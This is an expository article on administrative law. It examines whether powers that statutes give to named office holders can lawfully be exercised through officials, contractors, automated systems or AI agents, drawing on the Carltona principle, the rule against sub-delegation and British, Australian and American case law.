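# Whether an Office Holder's Legal Authority Can Be Delegated to AI Agents

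## Office holders, statutory powers and the ways of acting through others

Legislatures give most of the powers of modern government to the holders of named posts, such as a home secretary, a tax commissioner or a United States attorney. These office holders could personally make only a small fraction of the decisions that statutes assign to them. Officials make most of the decisions, outside experts supply some of the reasoning, and since the 1990s computers have produced a growing share of the results. Administrative law, which governs how public bodies use their powers, determines when an office holder may rely on such help. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and takes actions, such as sending notices or changing records, without anyone approving each step. Whether it can lawfully take an official's place depends on rules that judges and legislators made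 for human subordinates, and on a smaller number that they made for computers.

The two main questions are whether the power was exercised lawfully and who answers for the result. Courts decide the first through judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public body acted within the law, not whether it decided well. In parliamentary systems, the second depends largely on ministerial responsibility, the constitutional convention that a minister answers to the legislature for what the department does. Because the questions are separate, a minister may have to defend a foolish but lawful decision in Parliament, and a court may set aside a decision that nobody in Parliament objected to.

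### The office and the person who holds it

An office is a post that exists apart from whoever fills it. In the United Kingdom, the Interpretation Act 1978 provides that when an Act gives a power to the holder of an office "as such", whoever currently holds the office may use it, unless the contrary intention appears. When a minister resigns, the powers therefore stay with the post, and the successor can use them without new legislation. *The Judge Over Your Shoulder* (2022), the Government Legal Department's guide for civil servants, explains that ministers also exercise a small group of powers, the royal prerogative, that come from the Crown and not from statute. Only a legal person can receive a statutory power. In *A New 'Machinery of Government'*, Miller (2023), then Ombudsman of New South Wales, defines a legal person as a human being or a recognised entity, such as a statutory corporation,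 that can exercise powers and bear obligations.

A public body that acts without legal power acts *ultra vires*, Latin for "beyond the powers". A court can then quash the decision, which means treating it as if nobody had ever made it. A court can also quash a decision when the power exists but the wrong person used it.

A recent American case depended on this point. The Senate-confirmed US attorney for the Northern District of New York, the district's chief federal prosecutor, left office in February 2025, and the Attorney General appointed John Sarcone for an interim term of 120 days. When the term ended in July, the district's judges declined to appoint anyone. The Justice Department then made Sarcone first assistant in the office, on the theory that a first assistant automatically becomes acting US attorney, and separately delegated the powers of the post to him. By early August, Sarcone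 had obtained two grand jury subpoenas demanding documents from the office of New York's attorney general, Letitia James.

In *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* (2026), two of three Second Circuit judges upheld an order quashing the subpoenas. They held that the automatic rule covers only a first assistant who is already in place when the vacancy arises. They also held that the delegation did not make the subpoenas valid, because Congress had set exclusive routes for filling such posts temporarily and a general power to delegate was not one of them. The trial judge had called Sarcone's acts in the role "void or voidable", as quoted by Newsday, meaning either without effect from the start or valid until a court sets them aside. Law & Crime reported that the government remained free to reissue the subpoenas "through lawfully authorized officials". *US appeals court to hear DOJ bid to revive cases*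 (Goudsward, 2026) reports that a judge had already thrown out the cases against James and the former FBI director James Comey because of a similar defect in the appointment of the prosecutor who brought them. The Justice Department was due to argue its appeal in September 2026.

A court may let a decision stand even if the wrong person made it. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, the UK Supreme Court justice Lord Sales (2025) noted that an English court that finds a decision unlawful still has discretion over the remedy, though it will not refuse one without good reason.

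Sales argues that who decides matters because, if somebody else takes the decision, the person whom the legislature chose has not taken it and may shed a responsibility that properly belongs to that person. The American rule also rests on the constitution, which makes Senate confirmation a check on whom a president can put in power. *The Future of Administrative Discretions*, a 2023 speech by Perry, a judge of the Federal Court of Australia, sets out a more relaxed view held by the administrative lawyer John McMillan. He argued that a statute naming a minister should be presumed to show only who has political and managerial responsibility for the function. McMillan thought it could even damage public confidence if ministers personally decided individual cases, since people might suspect political bias. He accepted that the presumption should give way for some decisions.

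The disagreement matters a good deal when a machine is used, because a minister can answer for a computer system's output much more easily than she can claim to have formed the judgment behind it.

### Four ways of getting help

Perry distinguished who should formally hold a statutory power from "who, or what" should exercise it. The law recognises several relations between the holder and the helper, which people often confuse with one another.

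Using a tool is the least troublesome of these methods. When a tax officer adds up a bill on a calculator, the officer is clearly the only decision-maker.

An office holder may also take advice. A health minister, for example, may read a scientist's report on a herbal remedy and then decide whether to ban it. The Government Legal Department describes a case about such a ban in which the English Court of Appeal accepted that a minister could rely on a summary as long as it contained the material facts. But the decision must remain the minister's. As an example of improper delegation, Sales cited a case in which a home secretary had acted as a "rubber stamp" on the advice of others. The paperwork can look the same whether a minister considers the advice or merely rubber-stamps it, since either way there is a recommendation and a signature.

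Delegation transfers the legal power to decide. For example, if a licensing commissioner signs a document empowering a regional manager to grant licences, any licence the manager grants is the manager's own decision, and the manager must weigh the factors the statute requires. Whether the commissioner may delegate the power depends on the statute.

Finally, an office holder may act through someone whose act counts as the office holder's own. When a Home Office caseworker refuses a visa in the home secretary's name, in law the home secretary has refused it. Lawyers call this attribution. The home secretary transfers no power to the caseworker and may never have heard of the applicant. British courts apply attribution to officials in a minister's department under the Carltona principle, named after a 1943 case. Training slides by barristers at FTB Chambers (2020) collect judges' descriptions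 of the official as the minister's "alter ego" and of the relationship as neither agency nor delegation.

Delegation and attribution look alike from outside because a junior official handles the file in both. They differ in whose decision it is, which can affect how a citizen may challenge it. Perry pointed out that in Australia, a decision a minister makes personally is almost always exempt from merits review, in which a tribunal reconsiders the decision itself and not only its legality.

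Attribution would also suit a government best if it wanted AI to do the work, because the decision would count as the minister's without the minister seeing it. Sales warned against assuming that the Carltona principle extends from an authorised official to an automated system.

The same software can move between these relations without any change to its code. Suppose a program scores each benefit claim for fraud risk. An official who reads the file and weighs the score alongside other considerations is using it as something like advice. If the same official over time comes to accept every score without opening the file, a court might well find that the program has been making the decisions. Sales borrowed the phrase "judgmental atrophy" for this drift, and thought it could amount to improper delegation to an algorithm.

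### Duties and discretions

How much help the law allows an office holder depends partly on the kind of decision the statute requires. The Government Legal Department distinguishes duties, which are mandatory, from powers, which always leave the holder some discretion. Some duties have one right answer once the facts are known. Perry's example is a rule that automatically adds a charge when a penalty is paid late, so nobody has to exercise judgement.

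The High Court of Australia, in a passage that Perry quoted, defined a discretion as a process in which no consideration, and no combination of considerations, "is necessarily determinative of the result". Two reasonable people can lawfully reach opposite conclusions on the same facts. A court reviewing the late-payment charge can simply ask whether it was due, but a court reviewing a discretion asks whether the office holder weighed the relevant matters, ignored the irrelevant ones and reached a conclusion open to a reasonable person. If not, the court will usually quash the decision and send it back, because the legislature gave the choice to the office holder and not to the judge.

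The rule against fettering discretion follows from this. It forbids office holders to bind themselves to a rule, or to another's view, when the law requires a judgment on each case. Miller explains that Parliament, in granting a discretion, accepts that it cannot fix the right outcome in advance, so it would make no sense to let the administrator do so with a rigid rule. Administrators may still adopt policies, provided they remain willing to listen to the unusual case. Sales stressed the value of policies for consistency, and English courts sometimes even hold the state to a policy it has adopted.

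A 2016 Court of Appeal decision, *Naidu*, illustrates how easily this goes wrong. The Home Office had refused a man a business visa because his application contained a false document. He applied again with considerable new material, and the Home Office refused him again only because it had refused him before. The court held the second refusal irrational. Human officials made that mistake, but a computer would reliably carry out an instruction such as "refuse anyone previously refused".

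Duty and discretion are not always easy to separate. Some statutory conditions are worded as facts but take judgment to apply, such as whether a person is "of good character". A calculation can also be correct while the scheme around it is unlawful. In *Johnson* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered Universal Credit, a British welfare payment that depends on earnings in each monthly period. When a payday fell on a weekend or bank holiday and the wages arrived on a different date, some claimants' benefits swung sharply from month to month. The court found that the department had applied the regulations correctly, but held that the minister had acted irrationally in refusing to put in place a solution for these claimants. Someone had to decide whether to change the rules, and that decision involved a choice that calculating the payments did not.

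Older kinds of software need rules, so an agency that wants to automate has a reason to ask the legislature to replace a discretion with fixed criteria. Perry urged close scrutiny of such proposals. The change can make a decision much easier to automate lawfully, but it also removes anyone's power to make an exception.

### Three forms of automation

Automated decision-making is the use of software, whether fixed rules or AI, to make an official decision or part of one. In its oldest form, the software applies conditions that people wrote beforehand. Perry dated the first use of such systems in Australian government to 1994, at the Department of Veterans' Affairs, and said in 2023 that departments there relied on automated systems for hundreds of millions of decisions a year. The late-payment charge suits such systems well. An error in the code recurs in every case it affects, but the error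 is in a rule that a person wrote, so someone else can find it.

AI systems that make recommendations came later. They typically find patterns in past data and produce a score, a ranking or a draft, and an official then decides. Sales gave as British examples a Home Office tool that graded visa applications by risk and an algorithm the Department for Work and Pensions used to choose benefit claims to investigate. He observed that even well-informed people cannot predict the output of such systems, and that it may be hard to work out afterwards why a system produced it. Formally the output is advice, but a risk grade that determines how closely officials examine an application is already part of the decision.

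An AI agent goes further than fixed-rule software or a recommending system because it can take steps that nobody settled in advance and nobody checks before they take effect. Suppose a tax office instructs an agent to recover overdue debts. The agent might search the records, pick out a debtor, assess her plea of hardship, send a demand and then order her bank to pay over the money. Several of those steps may each fall under a separate statutory power, and assessing hardship involves discretion. Fixed-rule software can also send demands that no official has looked at, but people decided in advance which facts would trigger one. A recommending system can produce results that nobody foresaw, but an official decides whether to act on them.

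That makes it hard to describe the agent as a tool or an adviser, since no official takes the decision it is supposed to be helping with. Sales, who did not discuss agents by name, thought that the legal power to use AI may not be much of an issue where a person actively decides each case with its help. But where the person is out of the loop, or sits "over the loop" and supervises the system without taking part in individual cases, he thought a public body has to ask whether it has the power to make decisions like this at all. He added that the courts will also have to settle whether such a system's output is a "decision" in the sense that the statute requires.

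## How officials came to act in a minister's name, from 1943

The rule that an official's decision can count in law as the minister's own comes from a wartime dispute over a factory. The Defence (General) Regulations 1939 allowed certain British authorities to take possession of land when they thought the war effort or essential supplies required it. One was the Commissioners of Works, headed by the First Commissioner, who was also the Minister of Works and Planning. The ministry requisitioned Carltona Ltd's food factory. An assistant secretary, a fairly senior civil servant in the ministry, made the decision and signed the requisition letter on the commissioners' behalf.

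Carltona argued that the requisition was invalid because the regulations gave the power to the commissioners, and none of them had personally considered the matter. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument in *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943). Lord Greene said in the judgment that ministers have "functions so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them". There had been thousands of requisitions, he said, and nobody could suppose that the regulations required a minister to think about each one. Responsible officials normally exercised ministers' powers under the ministers' authority, and public business could not go on otherwise. British courts still start from this passage, and the UK Supreme Court quoted it at length in *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020).

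Lord Greene gave two separate grounds, which the Australian Government Solicitor sets out in *Delegations, authorisations and the Carltona principle* (2022), a briefing for government lawyers. They are the volume of government business and the minister's continuing responsibility to Parliament for what the official decides. The volume of business explains why Parliament must expect ministers to rely on other people, but not why those people should be officials, since an overworked minister could equally hire a private firm. The minister's responsibility to Parliament explains the choice of officials, because they work in a department that the minister runs and must answer for. Parliament can therefore still question the minister when an official makes a bad decision.

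### Acting in another's name

Courts treat the principle as attribution rather than delegation because the assistant secretary's decision was legally the minister's own. The Australian Government Solicitor explains that delegates sign in their own names and that, unless a statute provides otherwise, the person who delegated the power cannot direct how they decide or impose conditions on its use. An official acting under the Carltona principle signs for the office holder, sometimes with a facsimile of the office holder's signature.

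Under English law, a public authority that delegates a power must also keep enough control for the decision to remain recognisably its own. Illingworth points out in *Medieval institutions* that this requirement does not apply to Carltona decisions, because the minister is acting through the official and has delegated nothing.

For the same reason, Carltona authority does not have to be in writing. It can be implied from a department's settled practice, particularly for routine decisions. Delegation under a statute usually requires a signed document, and without one the delegate has no power. The Australian Government Solicitor still advises agencies to put Carltona authority in writing, since that makes it easier to establish who had authority to do what.

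A delegation continues when the office holder leaves, but Australian courts have not fully settled whether an authorisation does. A 1985 Federal Court decision, *Kelly v Watson*, suggested that an authorisation would lapse, as under the ordinary law of agency, which governs people who act for private principals. In 2003 the Full Court of the Federal Court held in *Mochkin* that authorisations under the income tax legislation continued.

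### Tax notices under a copied signature

Australia's High Court applied the principle to an office holder who was not a minister in *O'Reilly v State Bank of Victoria Commissioners* (1983). Income tax legislation empowered the Commissioner of Taxation to issue notices requiring anyone to provide information, evidence and documents. The legislation allowed him to delegate this power to his Deputy Commissioners, which he had done, but prohibited them from delegating it further. One Deputy Commissioner gave officers in the tax office written authority to issue the notices under a facsimile of his signature.

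The officers looked very much like sub-delegates, but according to Campbell's *Ostensible Authority in Public Law*, the majority treated them as agents who acted in the Deputy Commissioner's name and on his behalf. He had therefore not passed on his power, and the notices were valid.

The argument rested mainly on the volume of work. Chief Justice Gibbs thought that tax administration would collapse into chaos if the commissioner and his deputies had to deal personally with millions of assessments. Lord Greene's other ground, a minister's accountability to Parliament, applied less well because a tax commissioner does not sit in Parliament. Justice Wilson pointed to a longer chain of accountability, in which the permanent head of a department is accountable to a minister for work that others do in the head's name.

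Justice Mason dissented. He accepted that an agent differs from a delegate, but thought that an office holder could use an agent only for tasks that require neither discretion nor forming an opinion. Deciding whom to compel to produce documents involved considerable discretion. Campbell, an Australian law professor, also found the majority decision "not entirely satisfactory", because it gave little guidance on which powers an office holder may exercise through agents. She noted that legislatures require written delegations so that anyone can find out who holds a power and its limits. Mason's objection has some force, since a ban on sub-delegation achieves little if an office can get the same result by calling the junior officer an agent.

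Later Australian judges responded by examining more closely whether the office holder needed help. In *Din* (1997), the Federal Court held that officials could not approve English language tests, or the times and places for holding them, in the immigration minister's name. The minister had no pressing need to act through officials, he could have expressly delegated the power to them, and the choice of tests could have serious consequences for visa applicants. But the High Court approved *O'Reilly* again in 2021, so the distinction between agent and sub-delegate survives.

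### Immigration inspectors and prison governors

Two British cases about officials with their own statutory duties tested who counts as part of a minister's department. The first began in August 1988, when Shamusideen Oladehinde, a Nigerian student, admitted to an immigration officer that he had worked for two security firms in breach of the conditions of his stay. The officer telephoned an immigration inspector, who decided on the home secretary's behalf to deport Oladehinde, and the officer served the notice the same day. Julius Alexander, a visitor from St Vincent who had overstayed by more than three years, received his notice after a similar call the following month.

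Until that August, civil servants in the Home Office's deportation department took these decisions. The home secretary then authorised 14 of the 52 immigration inspectors to take them instead. The two men argued that members of the immigration service held a statutory office separate from the home secretary's department. The Immigration Act 1971 gave immigration officers the power to admit or refuse people at the border, but gave the home secretary the power to deport.

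The House of Lords dismissed their appeals in *Oladehinde v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (1990). Lord Griffiths found that immigration officers had been Home Office civil servants since 1905, and that the Act only assigned them some particular duties. In three other places the Act required the home secretary to act in person and "not by a person acting under his authority". Because Parliament had written that restriction three times, Lord Griffiths was very reluctant to imply it in a fourth place.

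The men also alleged that the officers who interviewed them had made the real decisions, which the inspectors had rubber-stamped by telephone. Both inspectors swore that they had received full oral reports and had decided for themselves, and the men's lawyers did not ask to cross-examine them. Lord Griffiths accepted the evidence but admitted to "some unease" about decisions made in this way, and would have preferred the inspectors to read a written report. He noted that the deportation department reviewed each case again before the home secretary signed an order, but recognised that the first decision created momentum that could be hard to reverse.

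Prison staff, by contrast, could not act in the minister's name. Kamel Bourgass and Tanvir Hussain, both serving life sentences, spent seven and six months respectively in solitary confinement in 2010. The Prison Rules allowed a governor to segregate a prisoner, but for no more than 72 hours "without the authority of the Secretary of State", who could authorise up to 14 days at a time. In practice, a senior prison officer chairing a review board inside the prison gave this authority. Sometimes the chair was the manager who had ordered the segregation.

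The government argued that under the Carltona principle the chair's decision was the Secretary of State's. In *R (on the application of Bourgass and another) v Secretary of State* (2015), the UK Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. A prison governor holds an independent statutory office, and the legislation gives some duties to governors and other powers to the Secretary of State. Lord Reed found that hard to reconcile with treating a governor and the Secretary of State as constitutionally the same person. He also relied on the purpose of the 72-hour limit, which was to protect prisoners from excessive isolation by local managers. That required officials independent of the prison to consider each case. Presumably an authorised official at the ministry could have done this, rather than the minister personally.

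After the judgment made the existing arrangement unlawful, ministers changed the rule. According to Parallel Parliament's *Prison and Young Offender Institution (amendment) Rules 2015 Debate* (2015), a minister told MPs in November 2015 that governors would now authorise segregation beyond 72 hours themselves and would need the Secretary of State's permission only beyond 42 days. This moved the outside check from the fourth day to the seventh week.

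### Gerry Adams and the detention orders

Judges disagreed for a long time about whether some powers are too serious for an official to exercise. In *Golden Chemicals* (1976), Justice Brightman of the High Court allowed an official to use a minister's power to ask a court to wind up a company. He recognised how much damage the power could do, but found no legal basis for separating serious powers from ordinary ones. He thought ministers dealt with grave cases personally for political rather than legal reasons. In *Doody*, in the early 1990s, the courts allowed junior ministers to fix the minimum terms that life prisoners must serve. The Court of Appeal thought Parliament must have known what a burden these cases would place on the home secretary. There had been 274 of them in 1990 alone.

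The UK Supreme Court returned to the question in the appeal of Gerry Adams, the former leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin. In July 1973 a Minister of State, who ranks below a Secretary of State, signed an interim custody order for Adams's detention without trial in Northern Ireland. Adams twice tried to escape and received sentences of 18 months and then three years. In 2009 he learned of a 1974 legal opinion in newly released government papers. In it, a government legal adviser thought that a court would probably require the Secretary of State to have considered each order personally. If so, Adams had never been in lawful custody and could not have been guilty of trying to escape from it.

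The UK Supreme Court accepted the argument and quashed both convictions. One paragraph of Article 4 of the Detention of Terrorists (Northern Ireland) Order 1972 allowed the Secretary of State to make an order if it appeared to the Secretary of State that a person was suspected of involvement in terrorism. Another required a Secretary of State, Minister of State or Under Secretary of State to sign "an interim custody order of the Secretary of State". Lord Kerr, writing for a unanimous court, reasoned that the drafters would not have separated making the order from signing it unless they wanted different people to be able to do each. If a junior minister both made and signed an order, it could hardly be called an order "of the Secretary of State".

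The seriousness of the power also supported this reading, since it allowed detention without trial for a potentially unlimited time, whereas the prisoners in *Doody* had at least had a trial. So did the fact that a minister could manage the work. Merlyn Rees, who became Northern Ireland Secretary in March 1974, had considered every such order himself. Lord Kerr thought Brightman had been wrong to treat seriousness as irrelevant, although in *Adams* he gave more weight to the wording.

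The order was invalid even though a minister, not an official, had signed it. He answered to Parliament himself, which largely met Lord Greene's concern about accountability. Responsibility to Parliament can justify the use of a substitute, but it does not override a statute that requires a particular person to decide.

Lord Kerr also doubted whether the law presumes that the Carltona principle applies unless Parliament excludes it. His provisional view, which the case did not require him to settle, was that courts should consider the framework of the legislation, its language and the importance of the subject matter, without any presumption. Departments had generally assumed that officials could act unless the statute clearly required the minister's personal decision. Landmark Chambers suggested in *The Gerry Adams judgment* that they might have to reconsider this.

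The think tank Policy Exchange objected that the judgment endangered a principle central to effective government, and warned that Adams and other former detainees might claim compensation. Lord Faulks and Lord Godson proposed an amendment to what became the Northern Ireland Troubles (Legacy and Reconciliation) Act 2023. Policy Exchange explained that the amendment would reverse the ruling on who could make the detention orders but would not restore Adams's convictions.

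Section 46 of the Act treats the orders as lawful even where a junior minister made them, and section 47 blocks claims for compensation. In February 2024 the High Court in Belfast declared parts of both sections incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, though the declaration did not itself repeal them. In October 2025 the government introduced a new Northern Ireland Troubles Bill, with replacement clauses meant to confirm that junior ministers could make the orders. The 2023 provisions concern only these old detention orders, so they do not affect Lord Kerr's approach to interpreting other statutes.

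### Requests that never reached the minister

Australia's Migration Act 1958 contains a much plainer restriction than the one in *Adams*. After a tribunal upholds a visa refusal, section 351 lets the minister substitute a more favourable decision if the minister thinks it is in the public interest. Only "the Minister personally" may use the power, and the minister has no duty even to consider using it. A minister who intervenes must give Parliament a statement of the reasons.

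Many disappointed applicants ask for this help. In 2016 the immigration minister instructed departmental officers to refer a first request only if they assessed it as having "unique or exceptional circumstances", and to "finalise" the others themselves. The instructions' examples of such circumstances included serious and irreversible hardship to an Australian family, and unfair results from applying the law.

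Martin Davis, a British citizen, arrived in Australia on a working holiday visa in 1997 and stayed for years, mistakenly believing he was a permanent resident. In May 2019 an assistant director in the department decided that his circumstances were not unique or exceptional, so his request never reached the minister. An officer of the same rank turned away a repeat request from a woman known as DCM20, a citizen of Fiji who had lived in Australia since the early 1990s.

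In *Davis v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2023), six of the seven judges of the High Court of Australia found for the two people whose requests officers had rejected. The officers had relied on the government's general executive power rather than section 351. That power lets departments carry out the ordinary work of administering legislation, but three of the judges, in joint reasons, held that a statute can limit it. Section 351 left the public interest for the minister alone to judge, they reasoned, so neither the minister nor an officer could use executive power to have someone else judge it. "Unique or exceptional circumstances" was in substance an approximation of the public interest, so an officer who rejected a request for lacking such circumstances had made the judgment reserved to the minister. The court declared that the officers'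 decisions had exceeded the executive power, so both requests still awaited a lawful answer.

The joint reasons allowed ministers to make considerable use of their departments. As in Britain, a minister may rely on officials' summaries, but if a summary omits a fact that the minister was legally bound to consider, the minister's ignorance of it does not make the decision valid. Under section 351, a minister could also personally decide in advance not to consider requests that failed objective criteria. Officers could then check requests against those criteria, because the minister would already have made the choice. But the minister could not adopt a blanket refusal to consider cases in which an officer thought intervention would be against the public interest.

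The judges contrasted the 2016 instructions with those from 2009. Under the 2009 instructions, officers who thought a first request was unexceptional still had to send the minister a short summary in a schedule, so that the minister could indicate whether to look further. The minister might spend only a few seconds on each case, but still made the decision to go no further. According to the joint reasons, an officer handling a repeat request could ask whether there was a basis on which the minister *might* find exceptional circumstances, but probably could not reject the request because the officer personally found none.

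### Who can act as the minister

Even where a statute allows the Carltona principle to apply, not everyone can act under it. Judges developed the conditions with civil servants in mind, and whether software could meet them is disputed. In *Oladehinde*, Lord Griffiths described the person acting for the minister as a member of the minister's department "for whom he accepts responsibility". That wording would seem to exclude contractors and separate public bodies, even if they did the work well.

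An official who belongs to the department can act for the minister despite having statutory duties of their own, but the House of Lords required that the minister's work not conflict with those duties or "embarrass" the official in performing them. The Home Office had barred inspectors from deciding any case they had handled as immigration officers. Lord Griffiths agreed with the bar because letting them decide those cases would be too much like letting a prosecutor judge his own case.

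The decision must also suit the official's grade and experience. In 1943, Lord Greene had treated this mainly as a political matter. A minister who gave important work to somebody too junior to do it competently would have to answer for that choice in Parliament. Lord Griffiths's version reads more like a legal condition. The two inspectors, with 24 and 22 years' experience, easily met it, so the House of Lords did not have to decide what would happen to a decision by an official who did not. The Australian Government Solicitor sees a strong argument against authorising an unqualified person where legislation gives a function to someone with specialist skills, such as a doctor.

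Finally, the official must have authority, whether written or implied from the department's practice, and must actually make the decision in the office holder's name. The inspectors' sworn evidence mattered because, if they had just repeated whatever the interviewing officers told them over the telephone, those officers would have been making the decisions, and the home secretary had never authorised them to deport anyone.

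## Limits on handing a statutory power to someone else

The Carltona principle lets officials in a minister's department decide in the minister's name. It does not let an office holder hand a decision to a contractor, another public body or another minister. Those cases fall under the ordinary rule that a delegate may not delegate (*delegatus non potest delegare*). The office holder counts as a delegate because the power came from the legislature, so passing it on is sub-delegation.

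The rule has roots in private business. Kreft's *Non Potest Delegari* describes the 1815 English case *Catlin v Bell*, in which a woman entrusted some hats to a ship's master to sell in the West Indies. He could not sell them there, so he passed them to somebody else to sell in Caracas, where an earthquake destroyed them. The court ruled against the master because the woman had placed a "special confidence" in him personally.

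A legislature can allow an office holder to delegate a power, so courts treat the maxim that a delegate cannot delegate as a presumption about what the legislature intended. The Canadian law professor John Willis gave the standard account in *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare* (1943). When a statute gives someone a discretion, he wrote, courts should assume that the legislature meant only that person to exercise it, unless the statute's language, scope or purpose indicates otherwise.

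The presumption can apply even to small matters. During the Second World War, the British agriculture minister delegated powers over farming to county committees. One committee decided that a farm should grow sugar beet and left its executive officer to choose the field. In *Allingham v Minister of Agriculture and Fisheries* (1948), the High Court held the resulting direction invalid because the committee was already the minister's delegate and nothing allowed it to delegate further. The committee could lawfully have asked the officer to recommend a field and then adopted the recommendation. Its power came from the same wartime regulations as the one in *Carltona*, but the committee was not a minister with a department.

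Many statutes expressly override the presumption against delegation. The Local Government Act 1972 allows English and Welsh councils to act through a committee, a sub-committee, an officer or another council. Courts hold councils to that list. In the 1980s, Hillingdon council in London let the chairman of its planning committee issue enforcement notices alone, and the courts held the notices invalid because a single councillor does not count as a committee.

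The Deregulation and Contracting Out Act 1994 lets a minister make an order authorising a private contractor to exercise some of the minister's functions, and it treats what the contractor does as the minister's own act. The contractor gets much the same status as a civil servant under the Carltona principle, but only because Parliament legislated for it. The Act generally excludes the making of regulations, powers to enter and search property, and functions that affect a person's liberty.

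### Film censors, dockers and a gravel pit

An office holder can give up control of a decision without formally delegating it. Middlesex County Council licensed cinemas under the Cinematograph Act 1909, on the condition that they show only films certified by the British Board of Film Censors, a body set up by the film industry. In *Ellis v Dubowski* (1921), the High Court held the condition invalid because the council had given the board the final decision on every film and had kept no power to allow one that the board rejected.

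London County Council used a slightly different condition, which barred cinemas from showing a film that the board had not passed unless the council itself consented. The High Court upheld this condition in *Mills v London County Council* (1925). In practice the board probably decided whether most films could be shown in either county, but a London cinema owner could ask the council to overrule it.

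In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), a statutory scheme gave local boards the power to discipline dockers, but the London board left suspensions to its port manager. He suspended several men without pay after a dispute about how to unload a cargo of sugar. They sued, and learned only when the board had to disclose its documents that it had never considered their cases. The Court of Appeal declared the suspensions void. Lord Justice Denning said that a body could often delegate administrative functions but rarely judicial ones, such as punishing a worker. He also held that the board could not validate the suspensions by approving them afterwards.

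The House of Lords softened Denning's distinction in *Vine v National Dock Labour Board* (1957), where a local board had left a docker's dismissal to a disciplinary committee. It held this dismissal void too, but some of the judges looked at the nature of the duty and at the person or body the scheme had chosen to perform it, rather than relying only on whether the function was "judicial". The board had no implied power to delegate a decision that could take away someone's livelihood.

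In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the High Court held that a minister's decision was unlawful even though he had made it himself. A company wanted to dig sand and gravel from good farmland in Surrey. The local planning authority refused permission, and the company appealed to the Minister of Housing. He dismissed the appeal, explaining that his policy was not to release such land for mineral working unless the Minister of Agriculture was "not opposed", which he was. The court accepted that the Minister of Housing could have a policy and could give a colleague's objection great weight. But he had treated the objection as conclusive, so the Minister of Agriculture had in effect decided an appeal that Parliament had given to the Minister of Housing. The Minister of Housing had also fettered his discretion, since his rule left him unable to consider the company's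 case properly.

### Taking advice and obeying it

These cases allow an office holder to rely heavily on somebody else's judgment. The committee in *Allingham* could have adopted its officer's choice of field, and a council could follow the film censors nearly all the time. But the office holder must have the power to reach a different answer and be open to using it. London County Council had reserved that power, and nothing suggested that it would refuse to use it. The Minister of Housing also had the power, but had announced that he would not use it while his colleague objected.

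It is harder to tell whether an office holder has handed over a power when they adopt another body's assessment as a general criterion. The Audit Commission, which used to rate the performance of English councils, decided to give a low overall rating to any council whose social services received the lowest score from a separate inspectorate. Ealing council argued that the commission had handed its judgment to the inspectorate, and won in the High Court. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in 2005, holding that the commission had used its own judgment when it decided how much the inspectorate's score should count.

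That reasoning could also have justified the Minister of Housing's decision, since he had written his own policy. One difference is that the commission was designing a general rating system, which needs fixed criteria, whereas the minister had to decide an individual appeal on its merits. In *Davis*, the High Court of Australia similarly accepted that a minister could personally set objective criteria for officers to apply. The more a criterion depends on someone else's evaluation of the individual case, the more it resembles the minister's policy in *Lavender*.

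It can also be hard to prove that an office holder let someone else make the decision. The Minister of Housing lost largely because his decision letter stated the policy frankly. He might well have won if the letter had mentioned the agricultural objection and then said that he had considered all the circumstances. The dockers found out who had suspended them because they brought an ordinary action, in which each side must disclose documents. Sales notes that judicial review normally involves neither disclosure nor oral evidence. The courts instead rely on a duty of candour, which requires the public body to explain the relevant facts fully.

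### Who must consider the evidence in the United States

American courts faced the same problem in a long dispute over livestock fees. In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, set the maximum fees that agents could charge for buying and selling animals at the Kansas City stockyards. The statute required a "full hearing" first. The agents alleged that Wallace had neither heard nor read the evidence. Another official had presided at the oral argument.

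In *Morgan v United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that the order would be invalid if the allegation was true. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear." An examiner could take the evidence in Wallace's place, and competent subordinates could sift and analyse it, but the officer who made the decision had to consider and weigh the evidence meant to justify it.

The case went back to the trial court, where Wallace testified that he had dipped into the transcript of more than 10,000 pages, read the agents' written arguments and the record of the oral argument, and discussed the findings with his staff. When the case returned to the Supreme Court in 1938, the justices did not hold this inadequate. They said that courts should not probe the Secretary's mental processes if he had given the hearing that the law required. But they set the order aside because officials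 who had argued the government's side had prepared the findings, and the agents had never had a fair chance to learn the government's claims and answer them.

In 1941 the Supreme Court gave the Secretary more protection from questioning. The agents' lawyers had questioned him at length about how he had reached a later order on the fees. Justice Frankfurter wrote that this should never have been allowed, because judges cannot be questioned that way either. Since *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v Volpe* (1971), a challenger has needed strong evidence of bad faith or improper behaviour to question an official about a decision that came with formal findings.

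Under the *Morgan* cases, an officer who signs without considering anything breaks the law, but a challenger can seldom prove it. This suits busy agencies and also protects officers who have stopped reading what subordinates send them.

Section 301 of Title 3 of the United States Code, which dates from the early 1950s, lets the president authorise other officials to perform functions that the law gives to the president, without approving each act. The authorisation must be in writing and published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The president can revoke it at any time and remains responsible for what the official does. A companion section excludes any function that the law forbids the president to delegate, or for which it names the officers who may receive it.

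Section 301 also limits who can receive delegated power to the heads of executive departments and agencies and other officials in them whose appointment requires the Senate's consent. This excludes most White House aides. Lawyers generally do not read the section as allowing the president to delegate decisions that the Constitution itself assigns to the president, such as whether to veto a bill or pardon an offender.

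### Subordinates and outsiders

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, distinguished sharply between delegating to an agency's own staff and delegating to anyone else in *United States Telecom Association v FCC* (2004). The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required established telephone companies to share parts of their networks with competitors. Under the Act, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to decide which parts competitors needed. The FCC left many of these decisions to state utility commissions, which would examine their local markets.

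The court held that the FCC could not delegate its power to state commissions, even though they were public bodies with relevant expertise. When Congress gives a power to a federal officer or agency, the court said, courts presume that a subordinate may exercise it unless there is evidence that Congress intended otherwise. They presume that outsiders may not, unless the agency shows that Congress authorised the transfer. The court reasoned that an agency remains responsible when it delegates internally, whereas delegating to outsiders blurs responsibility and may leave the decision to people who do not share the agency's national perspective.

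The FCC argued that the companies could still bring disputes to it, but the court did not think a vague possibility of later review was enough. The court did accept that an agency may make another body's approval a reasonable condition of its own approval, ask outsiders to gather facts, or take their advice. If the agency adopts the advice, it must still make the decision itself.

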